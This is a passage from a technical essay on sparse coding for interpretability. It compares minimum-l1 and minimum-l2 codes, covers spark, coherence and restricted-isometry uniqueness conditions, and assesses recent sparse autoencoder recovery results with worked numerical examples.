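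For x = (1, 1), the octahedron touches the line at a corner, (0, 0, 1.414). Contact at a corner is unusual and happens here because x lies exactly along d3. For x = (2, 1), the contact is on an edge, at (1, 0, 1.414), and two atoms are active.

### Why n atoms are enough

Some minimum-l1 solution always uses at most n atoms. Suppose an optimal code z has more than n nonzero coefficients. More than n atoms in n dimensions must be linearly dependent, so some nonzero v in the null space involves only the active atoms. Moving from z to z + tv doesn't change the reconstruction. Until a coefficient reaches zero, no coefficient changes sign, so the l1 norm changes at a constant rate. That rate must be zero, because otherwise moving in one direction or the other would reduce the norm and z wouldn't be optimal. We can therefore move along v without changing the norm until a coefficient reaches zero,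 which removes an atom from the code. Repeating this leaves at most n atoms.

In the two-dimensional example, the l1 norm rises by 0.59 per unit of t between t = 0 and t = 1, so the l1 norm of a code that uses all three atoms can always be reduced.

*The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) gets the same bound directly from the theory of linear programs, where some optimal solution has no more nonzero variables than equations. The bound still holds when coefficients must be nonnegative, because sliding until the first coefficient reaches zero never makes any coefficient negative. *On Representer Theorems and Convex Regularization* (2018) derives the corresponding bound for nonnegative linear programs.

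For a generic x, the minimum-l1 solution uses exactly n atoms, because any exact code needs at least n and the minimum-l1 solution uses at most n. Chen and colleagues point out that the active atoms then form a basis of the space, which is where the name basis pursuit comes from. Once we know which atoms are in the basis, we can find their coefficients by solving a linear system.

None of this assumes that x has any sparse structure. *Estimation in high dimensions* (2014) makes the same point about a related problem, in which the l1 minimizer only has to match noisy measurements. If the minimizer is unique, it has no more nonzero entries than there are measurements, even when the underlying vector isn't sparse.

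The minimum-l1 solution is usually unique too. Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, shows that the lasso solution is unique whenever the atoms are in general position. The lasso minimizes squared error plus an l1 penalty, so it matches the original autoencoder loss for a single vector and a fixed dictionary. General position roughly means that no atom or its negative lies on a flat surface determined by a few of the others. Atoms drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy this condition with probability one. According to *The Geometry of Uniqueness, Sparsity and Clustering in Penalized Estimation* (2020), the exact condition for uniqueness is the same for the lasso and basis pursuit.

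Identical atoms violate general position, and any split of a coefficient between them has the same l1 norm. Less obvious violations can also make the minimum-l1 solution non-unique. Tibshirani gives a problem with ten variables and five observations for which two algorithms returned different optimal solutions. One had four active variables and the other had three, so whether the fourth variable seemed to matter depended on the algorithm. Trained dictionaries are unlikely to violate general position exactly, but they may come close, and near-violations affect how the solution changes with x.

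### How the minimum-l1 code responds to small changes

As long as the same atoms stay active with the same signs, the minimum-l1 code is a linear function of x. When x crosses certain boundaries, the active set changes and another linear function takes over. For x = (a, b) with both numbers positive, the two-dimensional example has two such regions:

- If a is greater than b, the code is (a − b, 0, 1.414b).
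- If b is greater than a, the code is (0, b − a, 1.414a).

The vector (1.01, 1) therefore has the code (0.01, 0, 1.414), while (1, 1.01) has (0, 0.01, 1.414). This tiny change in x replaces d1 with d2 in the list of active atoms, although no coefficient changes by more than 0.01. Listing only the active atoms, without their coefficients, makes two nearly identical codes look different.

The minimum-l1 solution is only piecewise linear, so the code for a sum of two vectors need not equal the sum of their codes. The code for d1 is (1, 0, 0) and the code for d2 is (0, 1, 0), but the code for d1 + d2 is (0, 0, 1.414), which uses neither d1 nor d2. If a network added these two features together, the minimum-l1 code would contain only a third feature.

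When atoms are nearly parallel, a small change in x can also cause a large change in the minimum-l1 coefficients. For example, a different dictionary might have atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a third atom 0.01 radians (about 0.6 degrees) from (1, 0). If x equals (1, 0), the minimum-l1 solution gives (1, 0) a coefficient of 1 and the other atoms zero. If x then moves by 1% of its length to equal the third atom, that atom gets the coefficient of 1 and the others get zero. The minimum-l2 solution gives (1, 0) and the third atom about 0.5 each in both cases.

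Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that this sensitivity makes the l1 solution hard for a simple encoder to learn. Their measure of the sensitivity grows as the active atoms get closer to linear dependence and as they overlap more with the inactive atoms. They propose combining l1 penalties that vary by atom with an l2 penalty, which limits how fast the code can change. They acknowledge that an l2 penalty tends to activate groups of similar atoms together, which can make a code harder to interpret. The l2 penalty therefore makes the code more stable but also introduces some of the spreading that makes the minimum-l2 solution so dense.

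When the atoms are in general position, the l1 solution is unique and changes continuously, although it can change very steeply. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore overstate the problem in that case when they call the solution discontinuous. Their experiments also don't isolate the l1 norm as the cause. They trained autoencoders on artificial vectors of 256 numbers, each built from 16 of 1,024 known atoms. When the atoms overlapped heavily, more than 95% of a TopK autoencoder's atoms stopped activating, compared with about 41% for the new design. But TopK has no l1 penalty, so heavy overlap seems to be a problem for sparse autoencoders more generally.

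### Measuring density and concentration

The l0 norm is a crude way to compare codes because it ignores the size of the coefficients. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, start from a different intuition, that a code is sparse when a few coefficients hold most of the energy. Three measures cover both ideas:

- Density is the share of atoms with a nonzero coefficient, or l0/m.
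- The top-k energy share is the sum of the k largest squared coefficients, divided by the sum of all of them.
- The participation ratio is (Σz²)²/Σz⁴.

The participation ratio is a soft count of active atoms. If k coefficients have equal size and the rest are zero, the ratio is k²/k = k. If one of the k shrinks, the ratio falls gradually below k, while the l0 norm stays at k until that coefficient reaches zero. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes the same behavior when the ratio is used as a soft version of a matrix's rank. For the code (1, 0.1, 0), the l0 norm is 2 and the participation ratio is 1.02.

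Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen sparsity measures against six requirements, borrowed largely from the study of wealth inequality, and only the Gini index met all six. The participation ratio, whose reciprocal is on their list, fails the requirement that duplicating every coefficient should leave sparsity unchanged, because duplication doubles the ratio. This failure doesn't matter when comparing two codes from the same dictionary. For x = (1, 1), the Gini index ranks the two solutions in the same order as the participation ratio does, at 0.08 for minimum-l2 and 0.67 for minimum-l1, where higher means sparser.

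The table compares the two solutions for x = (1, 1) with the exact code that uses only d1 and d2.

| | Minimum-l2 | Minimum-l1 | d1 and d2 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | (0.5, 0.5, 0.707) | (0, 0, 1.414) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Density | 100% | 33% | 67% |
| l1 norm | 1.707 | 1.414 | 2 |
| Coefficient energy | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Energy share of the largest coefficient | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Participation ratio | 2.67 | 1 | 2 |

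The minimum-l1 solution is the most concentrated, but it has twice the energy of the minimum-l2 solution. By definition, the minimum-l2 solution has the least energy of all exact codes, so any sparser exact code must have more. The energy shares in the table are therefore percentages of different totals. The largest coefficient has 2 units of energy in the minimum-l1 solution and half a unit in the minimum-l2 solution, so its energy is four times as large in the minimum-l1 solution, although its share is only twice as large.

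Coefficient energy also differs from the energy of the activation vector, except in special cases such as a code whose active atoms are all perpendicular. Here the squared length of x is 2, which happens to equal the coefficient energy of two of the three codes. A statement such as "these features account for 90% of the energy" is ambiguous unless it specifies which energy and which code.

### A dictionary the size of GPT-2 small's

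With three atoms, the two solutions differ by modest factors. They differ much more at the size of the GPT-2 small dictionaries, with n = 768 and m = 24,576. The figures below come from a calculation for an idealized random dictionary, not from measurements on GPT-2. Assume that the atoms point in random directions and, for the minimum-l2 solution, that they also form a tight frame. (Independent random atoms do so only approximately, and would give an energy nearer ‖x‖²/31 than ‖x‖²/32.)

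The minimum-l2 coefficients are then the dot products with x, divided by 32. In 768 dimensions, the dot products of a fixed vector with random unit vectors closely follow a bell curve. The code uses all 24,576 atoms. The 50 largest coefficients lie more than about 3.1 standard deviations from zero, and each has about 11 times the average energy. But they make up only 0.2% of the coefficients, so keeping only these 50 would preserve about 2.3% of the code's energy.

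The n-atom bound limits the minimum-l1 solution to 768 atoms, or 3.1% of the dictionary. Random matrix theory also gives the approximate sizes of the solution's coefficients. They are distributed as if we drew a number from a normal distribution for each atom, kept only the amount by which it exceeded 2.15 standard deviations in either direction, and rescaled the result. One draw in 32 exceeds this threshold, which matches the 768 active atoms.

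| | Minimum-l2 | Minimum-l1 |
|---|---|---|
| Active atoms | 24,576 | 768 |
| Density | 100% | 3.1% |
| l1 norm, as a multiple of the length of x | about 22 | about 11 |
| Coefficient energy, as a share of the squared length of x | 3.1% | about 30% |
| Energy share of the 50 largest coefficients | about 2.3% | about 43% |
| Participation ratio | about 8,200 | about 170 |

The minimum-l1 solution is far more concentrated than the minimum-l2 solution by every measure, and it has about ten times the energy. But it isn't very sparse by the standards of interpretability research. It has 768 active atoms per token, while the released GPT-2 small autoencoders, which allow some reconstruction error, average between 12 and 71.

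### Sparsity that any vector would show

The calculation does not depend on x coming from a language model. A vector of pure noise would also have a minimum-l1 code with 768 active atoms and about 43% of its energy in the top 50. An analyst who decomposed noise with this dictionary could correctly report that 97% of the features were inactive. Under the l2 rule, all of the features would be active for the same vector, so both figures depend on the choice of rule as well as on the vector.

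The density also depends on the number of atoms, which the analyst chooses. The bound is n/m, so doubling the number of atoms halves it. With a million atoms, the minimum-l1 solution for a 768-dimensional vector would use less than 0.08% of the dictionary, even though it would still need 768 atoms and the network would be the same.

A sparse-looking l1 solution doesn't show that the original signal was sparse, though standard demonstrations of l1 minimization can suggest that it does. In *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), l1 minimization closely recovers a sparse signal from too few measurements. *Sparse Modeling in Quantum Many-Body Problems* (2019) reports an exact recovery in a case where l2 minimization fails because it distributes the weight among all components. Both demonstrations begin with a signal that is sparse by construction, so they show only that l1 can find a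 sparse code when one exists. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* itself describes sparsity as a structural assumption that makes recovery possible.

Chaudhry and colleagues note that in compressed sensing, the field that developed much of this theory, the number of active components is an unknown property of the data, whereas interpretability researchers usually choose it to balance readability against reconstruction error. With TopK, they set the number directly.

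Sparsity is more informative when considered together with accuracy. An exact code with far fewer than 768 atoms would be strong evidence of structure, because a generic vector has no such code. For approximate codes, random vectors provide a baseline. Even the best choice of 50 atoms from the random dictionary would capture at most about 70% of a random vector's squared length, and the best choice of 71 would capture at most about 82%. The released GPT-2 small autoencoders account for at least 91% of the variance at every layer, so activation vectors are clearly easier to describe than uniform noise.

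That still doesn't show that each vector is a sum of a few dozen meaningful features. If one direction accounts for most of the variance, as Delisle and Tan found in the middle layers of several models, a single atom can explain most of that variance. A fairer test would include a baseline of random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, decomposed by an autoencoder trained on them. The results would be evidence of structure beyond the mean and covariance only if the real activations decomposed better than the random vectors.

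## When the sparsest decomposition is unique, and when l1 finds it

An exact code with few active atoms would be good evidence of structure in an activation vector, but we would also have to find that code and know that no other is equally sparse. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) separates the question of whether a known dictionary determines the code from the question of whether the data determine the dictionary. Most of the classical theory concerns the first question and assumes that x is a sum of a few atoms.

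### Spark

The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. In the two-dimensional example, no two atoms are parallel, but all three together are dependent, so the spark is 3. In n dimensions any n + 1 atoms are dependent, so the spark of an overcomplete dictionary is at most n + 1.

If an exact code has fewer than spark/2 nonzero coefficients, every other exact code has more nonzero coefficients than it does. This result goes back to Donoho and Elad (2003), *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*. The proof is the subtraction argument used earlier for ties. If a code had k < spark/2 active atoms and another exact code had k or fewer, their difference would give a linear dependence among at most 2k atoms, which is impossible because 2k is less than the spark.

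With a spark of 3, the theorem guarantees uniqueness only for one-atom codes. This includes (0, 0, √2) for x = (1, 1), but not the two-atom codes for x = (2, 1), which tie for sparsest.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2019), in *On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation*, show that almost every dictionary gives unique k-atom codes when the dimension n is at least 2k. They construct a polynomial in the dictionary's entries that is nonzero exactly when these codes are unique. A polynomial that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set with no volume, so the exceptional dictionaries have no volume. In 768 dimensions, the result covers codes with up to 384 atoms, far more than the 12 to 71 that the GPT-2 small autoencoders use.

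Spark depends only on whether atoms are exactly linearly dependent. Two atoms a thousandth of a degree apart count as independent, although swapping one for the other barely changes the reconstruction. Computing the spark of a large dictionary is also NP-hard. We need a quantity that is easy to compute and measures how close the atoms are to being dependent.

### Mutual coherence

Mutual coherence, μ, is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms. It limits how a null-space vector can distribute its weight. Suppose Dv = 0, and take the dot product of both sides with atom i. Because the atom has length 1, vᵢ equals minus the sum of the other entries, each multiplied by its atom's dot product with atom i. Those dot products are at most μ in size, so |vᵢ| ≤ μ(‖v‖₁ − |vᵢ|), or

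|vᵢ| ≤ μ/(1 + μ) · ‖v‖₁

No entry can hold more than a share μ/(1 + μ) of the l1 norm. The shares add up to 1, so v must have at least 1 + 1/μ nonzero entries, and the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ. A code with k active atoms is therefore the unique sparsest one if

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

Under the same condition, l1 minimization finds that code. Any other exact code has the form z + v, where v is a nonzero vector that the dictionary maps to zero. On the k active atoms, adding v lowers the l1 norm by at most the sum of |vᵢ| over those atoms. On every other atom z is zero, so adding v raises the norm by |vᵢ|. The total norm therefore rises if the active atoms account for less than half of v's l1 norm. Their share is at most kμ/(1 + μ), which is less than half when k satisfies the bound.

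So when the inequality holds, we can find the sparsest code with a linear program instead of searching over all subsets of atoms. Bruckstein and colleagues emphasize that conditions of this kind are easy to verify. They are only sufficient conditions, however, so a code that fails them may still be unique.

### Five atoms and three different answers

Outside the bound, the sparsest code and the minimum-l1 code can have no atom in common. Consider five atoms in three dimensions, rounded to length 1:

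- a1 = (0.866, 0.5, 0) and a2 = (−0.866, 0.5, 0)
- a3 = (0, 0.8, 0.6)
- a4 = (0.52, 0.8, −0.3) and a5 = (−0.52, 0.8, −0.3)

Let x = (0, 1, 0). The first and third coordinates of a1 and a2 cancel, and their second coordinates add up to 1, so a1 + a2 = x. The other three atoms add up to (0, 2.4, 0), so giving each a coefficient of 1/2.4 ≈ 0.417 also produces x.

| | Sparsest | Minimum-l1 | Minimum-l2 |
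|---|---|---|---|
| Code | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.417, 0.417, 0.417) | (0.207, 0.207, 0.331, 0.331, 0.331) |
| Active atoms | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| l1 norm | 2 | 1.25 | 1.40 |
| Coefficient energy | 2 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The minimum-l2 code is Dᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹x. Here DDᵀ is diagonal with middle entry 2.42, so each coefficient is the atom's second coordinate divided by 2.42.

We can check the minimum-l1 code without solving a linear program by using the vector y = (0, 1.25, 0). Its dot product with a1 and a2 is 0.625, and with a3, a4 and a5 it is 1. For any exact code z, x·y equals Σzᵢ(aᵢ·y), which can't exceed ‖z‖₁ because no aᵢ·y exceeds 1 in absolute value. Since x·y = 1.25, every exact code has an l1 norm of at least 1.25, and the three-atom code has exactly this norm. A code with this norm can't use a1 or a2, because their dot products with y are below 1, and the other three atoms are linearly independent,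 so the solution is unique. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, base their main proof on constructing such a vector, known as a dual vector.

The sparsest code is unique too, although none of the theorems above guarantees it. With a spark of 4 and a coherence of 0.85, both bounds guarantee uniqueness only for one-atom codes, and this code uses two. The sparsest code and the minimum-l1 code are both nonnegative, so a standard autoencoder could in principle return either. If a network had built x by adding a1 and a2, the minimum-l1 solution would attribute x to three atoms that the network did not use. Those three atoms give a lower l1 norm because they point closer to x and less of their length cancels when they are added.

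Orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard search method, finds yet another code. It adds one atom at a time, choosing the atom with the largest dot product (ignoring sign) with the part of x that the current code leaves unexplained, and refits all the coefficients after each addition. The first choice here is always a3, a4 or a5, whose dot products with x are 0.8, compared with 0.5 for a1 and a2. Depending on how it breaks ties, the method ends with 0.4 of a2, 0.333 of a3 and 0.667 of a4, or with the mirror image of that code. The l1 norm is 1.4 either way. The method misses the two-atom code because finding it would require starting with an atom that has a smaller dot product with x. *Greed is Good* (Tropp, 2004) gives a single condition under which both orthogonal matching pursuit and l1 minimization recover the sparsest code, but this dictionary is too coherent to meet it.

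### How many atoms the coherence bound covers

With more atoms than dimensions, some atoms have to overlap, and the Welch bound says by how much. Consider the m-by-m matrix DᵀD, which contains the dot products of all pairs of atoms. Its eigenvalues add up to m, and at most n of them are nonzero, so the sum of their squares is at least m²/n. This is also the sum of all the squared dot products. Removing the m dot products of atoms with themselves and averaging over the remaining m(m − 1) gives

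μ² ≥ (m − n)/(n(m − 1))

For n = 768 and m = 24,576, μ is at least 0.0355. The coherence bound then requires k < 14.6, so it covers at most 14 active atoms, even for the best possible dictionary. A smaller dictionary hardly helps unless it is barely overcomplete, because the Welch bound is already close to its limit of 1/√n. Increasing n raises the number of atoms covered, but slowly. For the widest vectors in the Qwen-Scope release, which have 5,120 numbers, the bound would cover fewer than 40 active atoms even with the best possible dictionary, and those autoencoders use 50 or 100.

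Real dictionaries fall far short of the best case. Among 24,576 randomly directed atoms in 768 dimensions, the closest pair would have a cosine similarity of about 0.21, and the bound would cover two active atoms. A single pair with a cosine similarity of 1/3 or more (an angle of about 70 degrees or less) reduces the bound to one active atom for every vector, including vectors that use neither atom in the pair. Near-duplicates are much closer than that. *Beyond SAEs* counts duplicated atoms in dictionaries trained on DINOv2, an image model. In one set of runs with about 32 active atoms, ReLU autoencoders had 26 duplicated atoms on average, TopK autoencoders had 3, and a design based on matching pursuit had 352.

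### The restricted isometry property

Candes and Tao look at sets of atoms instead of pairs. Their restricted isometry constant δₖ is the smallest number for which every code with at most k nonzero coefficients satisfies

(1 − δₖ)‖z‖₂² ≤ ‖Dz‖₂² ≤ (1 + δₖ)‖z‖₂²

A small δₖ means that any k atoms behave almost as if they were perpendicular, although the whole dictionary is highly dependent. If δ₂ₖ is less than 1, every k-atom code is unique among codes of that size. The difference between two such codes has at most 2k nonzero entries, so a nonzero difference can't give a reconstruction of zero. Candes and Tao show that l1 minimization finds the code if δₖ + δ₂ₖ + δ₃ₖ is less than 1/4, a stronger condition that involves sets of up to 3k atoms.

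Unlike spark, this property also limits how much two codes can differ when their reconstructions are inexact. Suppose two k-atom codes each reconstruct x with an error of length at most ε. Their reconstructions then differ by at most 2ε, so the codes differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ₂ₖ). For two near-duplicate atoms with a cosine similarity of 0.99, δ₂ is 0.99 and the square root is 0.1, so the codes could differ by up to 20ε.

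Trained autoencoders have large enough errors that the bound allows very different codes even when δ₂ₖ is zero, its best possible value. The TopK autoencoder that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had an average squared error of 0.166 on vectors of length 1, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.41. With δ₂ₖ at zero, the bound allows two codes to differ by 0.81, and the codes themselves would have a length of only about 0.9.

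The guarantees for l1 are also very conservative. For a random dictionary with twice as many atoms as dimensions, Candes and Tao prove recovery when the code uses at most 0.023% of the atoms. With 24,576 atoms in 12,288 dimensions, that is five atoms. They call their numerical bounds "overly pessimistic", and in their experiments l1 minimization recovered codes that used up to about 17% of the atoms, which would be more than 4,000 of the 24,576.

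### Typical codes

The gap exists because the theorems cover every possible code, including the worst choice of atoms and signs. Donoho and Tanner (2005), in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*, calculate what happens for a typical code. The codes with an l1 norm of at most 1 form an m-dimensional version of the octahedron, and multiplying by D projects this shape into n dimensions. Each choice of active atoms and signs corresponds to a face of the shape. The l1 method recovers the codes with that choice if and only if the face is still on the surface after the projection.

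In the two-dimensional example, the octahedron flattens into a hexagon with corners at plus and minus d1, d2 and d3. The edge from d1 to d2 lies inside the hexagon, below the corner at d3, so minimizing l1 gives √2d3 instead of d1 + d2. The edge from d1 to d3 stays on the boundary, so minimizing l1 recovers every positive combination of those two atoms.

For large random dictionaries with many atoms per dimension, almost all faces survive when k is below roughly

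n/(2 log(m/n))

Here log is the natural logarithm. With n = 768 and m = 24,576, the formula gives a threshold of about 110 active atoms for typical codes. Solving for the threshold numerically gives a more accurate figure of about 105. For l1 to recover every code, their similar formula gives a limit of 49, which is an overestimate. For the same dictionary, coherence guarantees recovery of codes with up to two atoms.

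The change at the threshold is abrupt. If x is a sum of 90 randomly chosen atoms, l1 minimization will almost certainly return those 90, but if x is a sum of 150, it will normally return a code with 768 atoms, as it would for noise. The GPT-2 small autoencoders average at most 71 active atoms, so they would be below the threshold.

The result may not apply to them, because it assumes random atoms, a random choice of which atoms are active, and an exact sum. *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry* (2009) extends the thresholds to many other kinds of random matrix, but a trained dictionary isn't random. Atoms for related topics probably point in similar directions and are often active on the same text, so the sets of active atoms that matter most may be far from typical.

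### Nonnegative coefficients

Standard autoencoders allow only nonnegative coefficients, which makes recovery somewhat easier. At 32 atoms per dimension, the typical-case threshold in 768 dimensions rises from about 105 atoms to about 125. With only two atoms per dimension, Donoho and Tanner give a larger increase, from 38% to 56% of n.

The advantage comes from a weaker condition on the dual vector y. When coefficients can have either sign, a code is the unique minimum-l1 solution if its active atoms are linearly independent and some y has a dot product of 1 or −1 with each of them (matching the sign of the coefficient) and strictly between −1 and 1 with every inactive atom. When coefficients must be nonnegative, the dot products with inactive atoms only need to be less than 1, with no lower bound. *Equivalence and Strong Equivalence between Sparsest and Least ℓ1-Norm Nonnegative Solutions*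 (2013) develops this kind of condition into a necessary and sufficient test.

An atom nearly opposite to an active atom therefore does no harm, though a near-duplicate pointing the same way still does. Nearly opposite pairs are common in ReLU and TopK dictionaries and push μ close to 1, so the ordinary coherence bound overstates the problem for these autoencoders.

A sparse code may even be the only nonnegative code of any kind, in which case we don't need to minimize anything. Wang and colleagues, who proved the hyperplane condition, show that at least 2k + 1 dimensions are needed for this to hold for every k-atom code. A dictionary built from Fourier waves achieves it with exactly that many. In 768 dimensions this would allow codes of up to 383 atoms, but only if the dictionary's atoms all lie on one side of a hyperplane, and trained atoms probably don't.

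### Nelson and colleagues' test on trained autoencoders

Nelson and colleagues apply this theory to sparse autoencoders. Their impossibility theorem uses a dictionary of k perpendicular atoms and two mixtures to show that a fixed dictionary can leave the codes undetermined. The same dictionary applies to every continuous encoder, error tolerance and set of inputs, as long as some reconstruction uses the plane that contains the mixtures. Under that condition, a second continuous encoder always gives equally good reconstructions with no more than k atoms but activates different atoms on some input.

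They then look for a checkable condition that rules this out. The full restricted isometry property is intractable to check because it covers every possible set of atoms. Their approximate version covers only sets that occur in practice. It requires the atoms active on one input, combined with those active on another, to behave almost as if they were perpendicular.

If two separately trained autoencoders both satisfy the condition and have small enough errors, their dictionaries and codes must nearly agree after reordering the atoms and flipping signs. The differences shrink to zero as the errors do. The theorem also assumes that atoms occur in varied enough combinations and that each active set appears with varied enough coefficients. While checking the proof in Lean with help from GPT-6 Astra, the team found that the last assumption was too weak as first stated, and replaced it.

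For k = 40, the theorem requires an error of less than about 1/150 of the vector's length on every input, even when the active atoms are perpendicular. That is a squared error of about 0.00004, compared with the 0.166 measured on Pythia-160M. The theorem describes what would make codes reproducible, but it doesn't apply to the autoencoders in the experiments.

The experiments used four autoencoder designs, all with 40 of 4,096 atoms active. The first was an ordinary TopK autoencoder. The second kept the 40 largest encoder outputs regardless of sign, which allowed negative coefficients. The third added a penalty that pushes active atoms toward being perpendicular, and the fourth also replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its code over five steps. The team trained several autoencoders of each design from different random starting points, matched the atoms of each pair by cosine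 similarity, and compared which atoms were active on the same input. They also ran orthogonal matching pursuit on each learned dictionary and compared those codes in the same way.

The table gives the number of active atoms that two runs share, divided by the number that at least one of them uses. A value of 0.4 means that about 23 of each run's 40 active atoms match.

| Design | Synthetic, encoder | Synthetic, pursuit | Pythia-160M, encoder | Pythia-160M, pursuit | DINOv2, encoder | DINOv2, pursuit |
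|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.172 | 0.398 | 0.350 | 0.519 | 0.320 |
| Negative coefficients allowed | 0.487 | 0.914 | 0.631 | 0.398 | 0.524 | 0.374 |
| With penalty | 0.487 | 0.913 | 0.526 | 0.472 | 0.585 | 0.386 |
| With penalty and five-step encoder | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.343 | 0.356 | 0.305 |

On the synthetic vectors, which have exact 40-atom codes, allowing negative coefficients raised the overlap to 0.914 for matching pursuit but only to 0.487 for the one-step encoder. The learned dictionaries were good enough to determine the codes, but the one-step encoder failed to find them. The five-step encoder removed almost all of the disagreement, and its overlap was still 0.873 on a harder synthetic set with clustered true atoms. TopK did poorly partly because the setup made half of the true coefficients negative, so TopK would need two atoms for each true one.

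On real activations, allowing negative coefficients also raised the overlap, although the encoder's overlap hardly changed on DINOv2. The five-step encoder's gains in agreement didn't carry over to these activations. It again gave the lowest errors, cutting the squared error from 0.179 to 0.148 on Pythia-160M and from 0.237 to 0.191 on DINOv2, but the overlap between runs fell from 0.526 to 0.375 on Pythia-160M and from 0.585 to 0.356 on DINOv2. Nelson and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of training and add that the autoencoders may be too small to represent the data properly. A simpler possibility is that if real activation vectors have no exact code with 40 of these atoms, many different codes may have similar errors, and a more powerful encoder will pick among them less predictably.

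The penalty improved matching pursuit's overlap on Pythia-160M from 0.398 to 0.472 but reduced the encoder's from 0.631 to 0.526. The team measures how far the active atoms are from perpendicular by summing each atom's squared cosine similarities with the others in a set of 80, then averaging over the set. Random atoms in 768 dimensions would score about 0.10. On Pythia-160M, the TopK dictionary scored 0.183 without the penalty and 0.114 with it. Because the score is an average, it can stay low even when two atoms are nearly identical. Such a pair would add only about 0.025 to its set's score but would make the isometry constant close to 1.

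On real activations, the encoder's codes agreed more between runs than matching pursuit's did, for all four designs. This doesn't mean they are more accurate, because an encoder that ignored its input and always activated the same 40 matched atoms would agree perfectly between runs. Matching pursuit isn't a reliable reference either, although the paper calls it an oracle, because it can miss the sparsest code, as it did with the five atoms.

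All of these comparisons are between separately trained models, each with its own dictionary. On Pythia-160M, matched atoms from two TopK runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.813, or an angle of about 36 degrees. Two such dictionaries could give different active atoms even if each determined its codes uniquely. The experiments therefore don't measure the ambiguity in the impossibility theorem, which concerns one dictionary. Measuring that would require fixing a trained dictionary and searching for different 40-atom codes that reconstruct the same vector with nearly the same error.

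### What other recovery theorems assume

Other recent theorems address whether an autoencoder recovers the true features a network uses, assuming that such features exist. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, find that in general it doesn't. They show that it does in the limit where each feature is almost always absent, so that nearly every vector with any active feature has exactly one. This result also assumes that no two features point in similar directions. The autoencoders in use have dozens of active atoms per token, far from that limit.

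In one of their counterexamples, three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with true coefficients 0.5, 1 and 0.8. The last two mostly cancel, leaving x = (0.5, 0.2), and the autoencoder returns (0.5, 0.2, 0). Cui and colleagues call this feature shrinking. But this code reconstructs x exactly, is sparser than the true one, and has a smaller l1 norm. The error here comes from the preference for sparsity rather than the encoder, since no rule that prefers sparse codes could recover the true coefficients from x.

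In their other counterexample, three directions in a plane lie 120 degrees apart, and the true coefficients are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Subtracting 0.3 from all three leaves x unchanged, so the sparsest nonnegative code is (0.4, 0.2, 0). The autoencoder returns (0.3, 0, 0), which is not the true code and does not reconstruct x exactly. The one-step encoder does worse here than l1 minimization would.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also assume extreme sparsity, as well as independent features whose directions overlap little. This lets them replace the training loss with a sum of terms that each involve one feature. They still prove that an autoencoder can reach zero loss without recovering any true feature. For example, a ReLU autoencoder with two atoms per coordinate axis, one for each direction, can reconstruct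 every vector exactly by copying each coordinate's size to the atom that matches its sign. This code activates about as many atoms as there are dimensions, so a strict limit on active atoms would exclude it, but the loss they analyze has no sparsity term.

Exact recovery can also be proved with a condition on spark instead of extreme sparsity. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, prove it when every vector is an exact sum of at most k true atoms with nonnegative coefficients, the true dictionary's spark is greater than 2k, and some atoms occur more often than others, which fixes their order. In a synthetic test with 100 atoms in 80 dimensions and five active, the atoms learned by their ordered design had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the true ones, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary design. They also cite a result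 by Song and colleagues that a TopK autoencoder with exact sparsity and zero error must have a spark greater than 2k. This holds only if the encoder returns the right code for every possible k-atom combination. Zero error on the training data isn't enough, because the dictionary in Nelson and colleagues' theorem can also achieve it, even though three of its atoms lie in one plane.

The uniqueness guarantee also depends on the amount of data. Garfinkle and Hillar prove that a dictionary and its codes are unique, up to noise, given a large enough sample of varied codes. They don't assume extreme sparsity, and some of the dictionary is recoverable even when the spark condition fails. But for m atoms with k active, their guarantee requires m(k − 1)C(m, k) + m vectors. For 4,096 atoms with 40 active, that is more than 10^101, while Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion. Far fewer may be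 enough in practice, and Garfinkle and Hillar describe the necessary number as an open problem.

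## Which code a trained autoencoder returns

The encoder of a trained autoencoder multiplies the activation vector x by a fixed matrix, adds fixed offsets and sets most of the results to zero. It doesn't search for the sparsest code or the one with the smallest norm, so the code it returns is usually neither the minimum-l2 nor the minimum-l1 solution. The code usually doesn't reconstruct x exactly either.

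The encoder in the two-dimensional example uses d1, d2 and d3 as detectors, with offsets of −1, −1 and 0. For x = (1, 1) it happens to return the minimum-l1 solution, but for x = (2, 1) it doesn't:

| | Code | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | (1, 0, 2.12) | (2.5, 1.5) |
| Minimum-l1 | (1, 0, 1.41) | (2, 1) |
| Minimum-l2 | (1.25, 0.25, 1.06) | (2, 1) |

The encoder activates the same two atoms as the minimum-l1 solution, but its coefficient for d3 is too large because the d3 detector also responds to the part of x that d1 supplies. Different weights could correct the coefficients for this vector, but no ReLU encoder returns the minimum-l1 solution for every x. The minimum-l1 coefficient of d3 is 0 at (2, 0) and (0, 2), but √2 at their midpoint, (1, 1). A ReLU encoder's output at a midpoint is never more than the average of its outputs at the two ends, so an encoder that returns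 0 for d3 at both ends also returns 0 at (1, 1).

### The amortization gap

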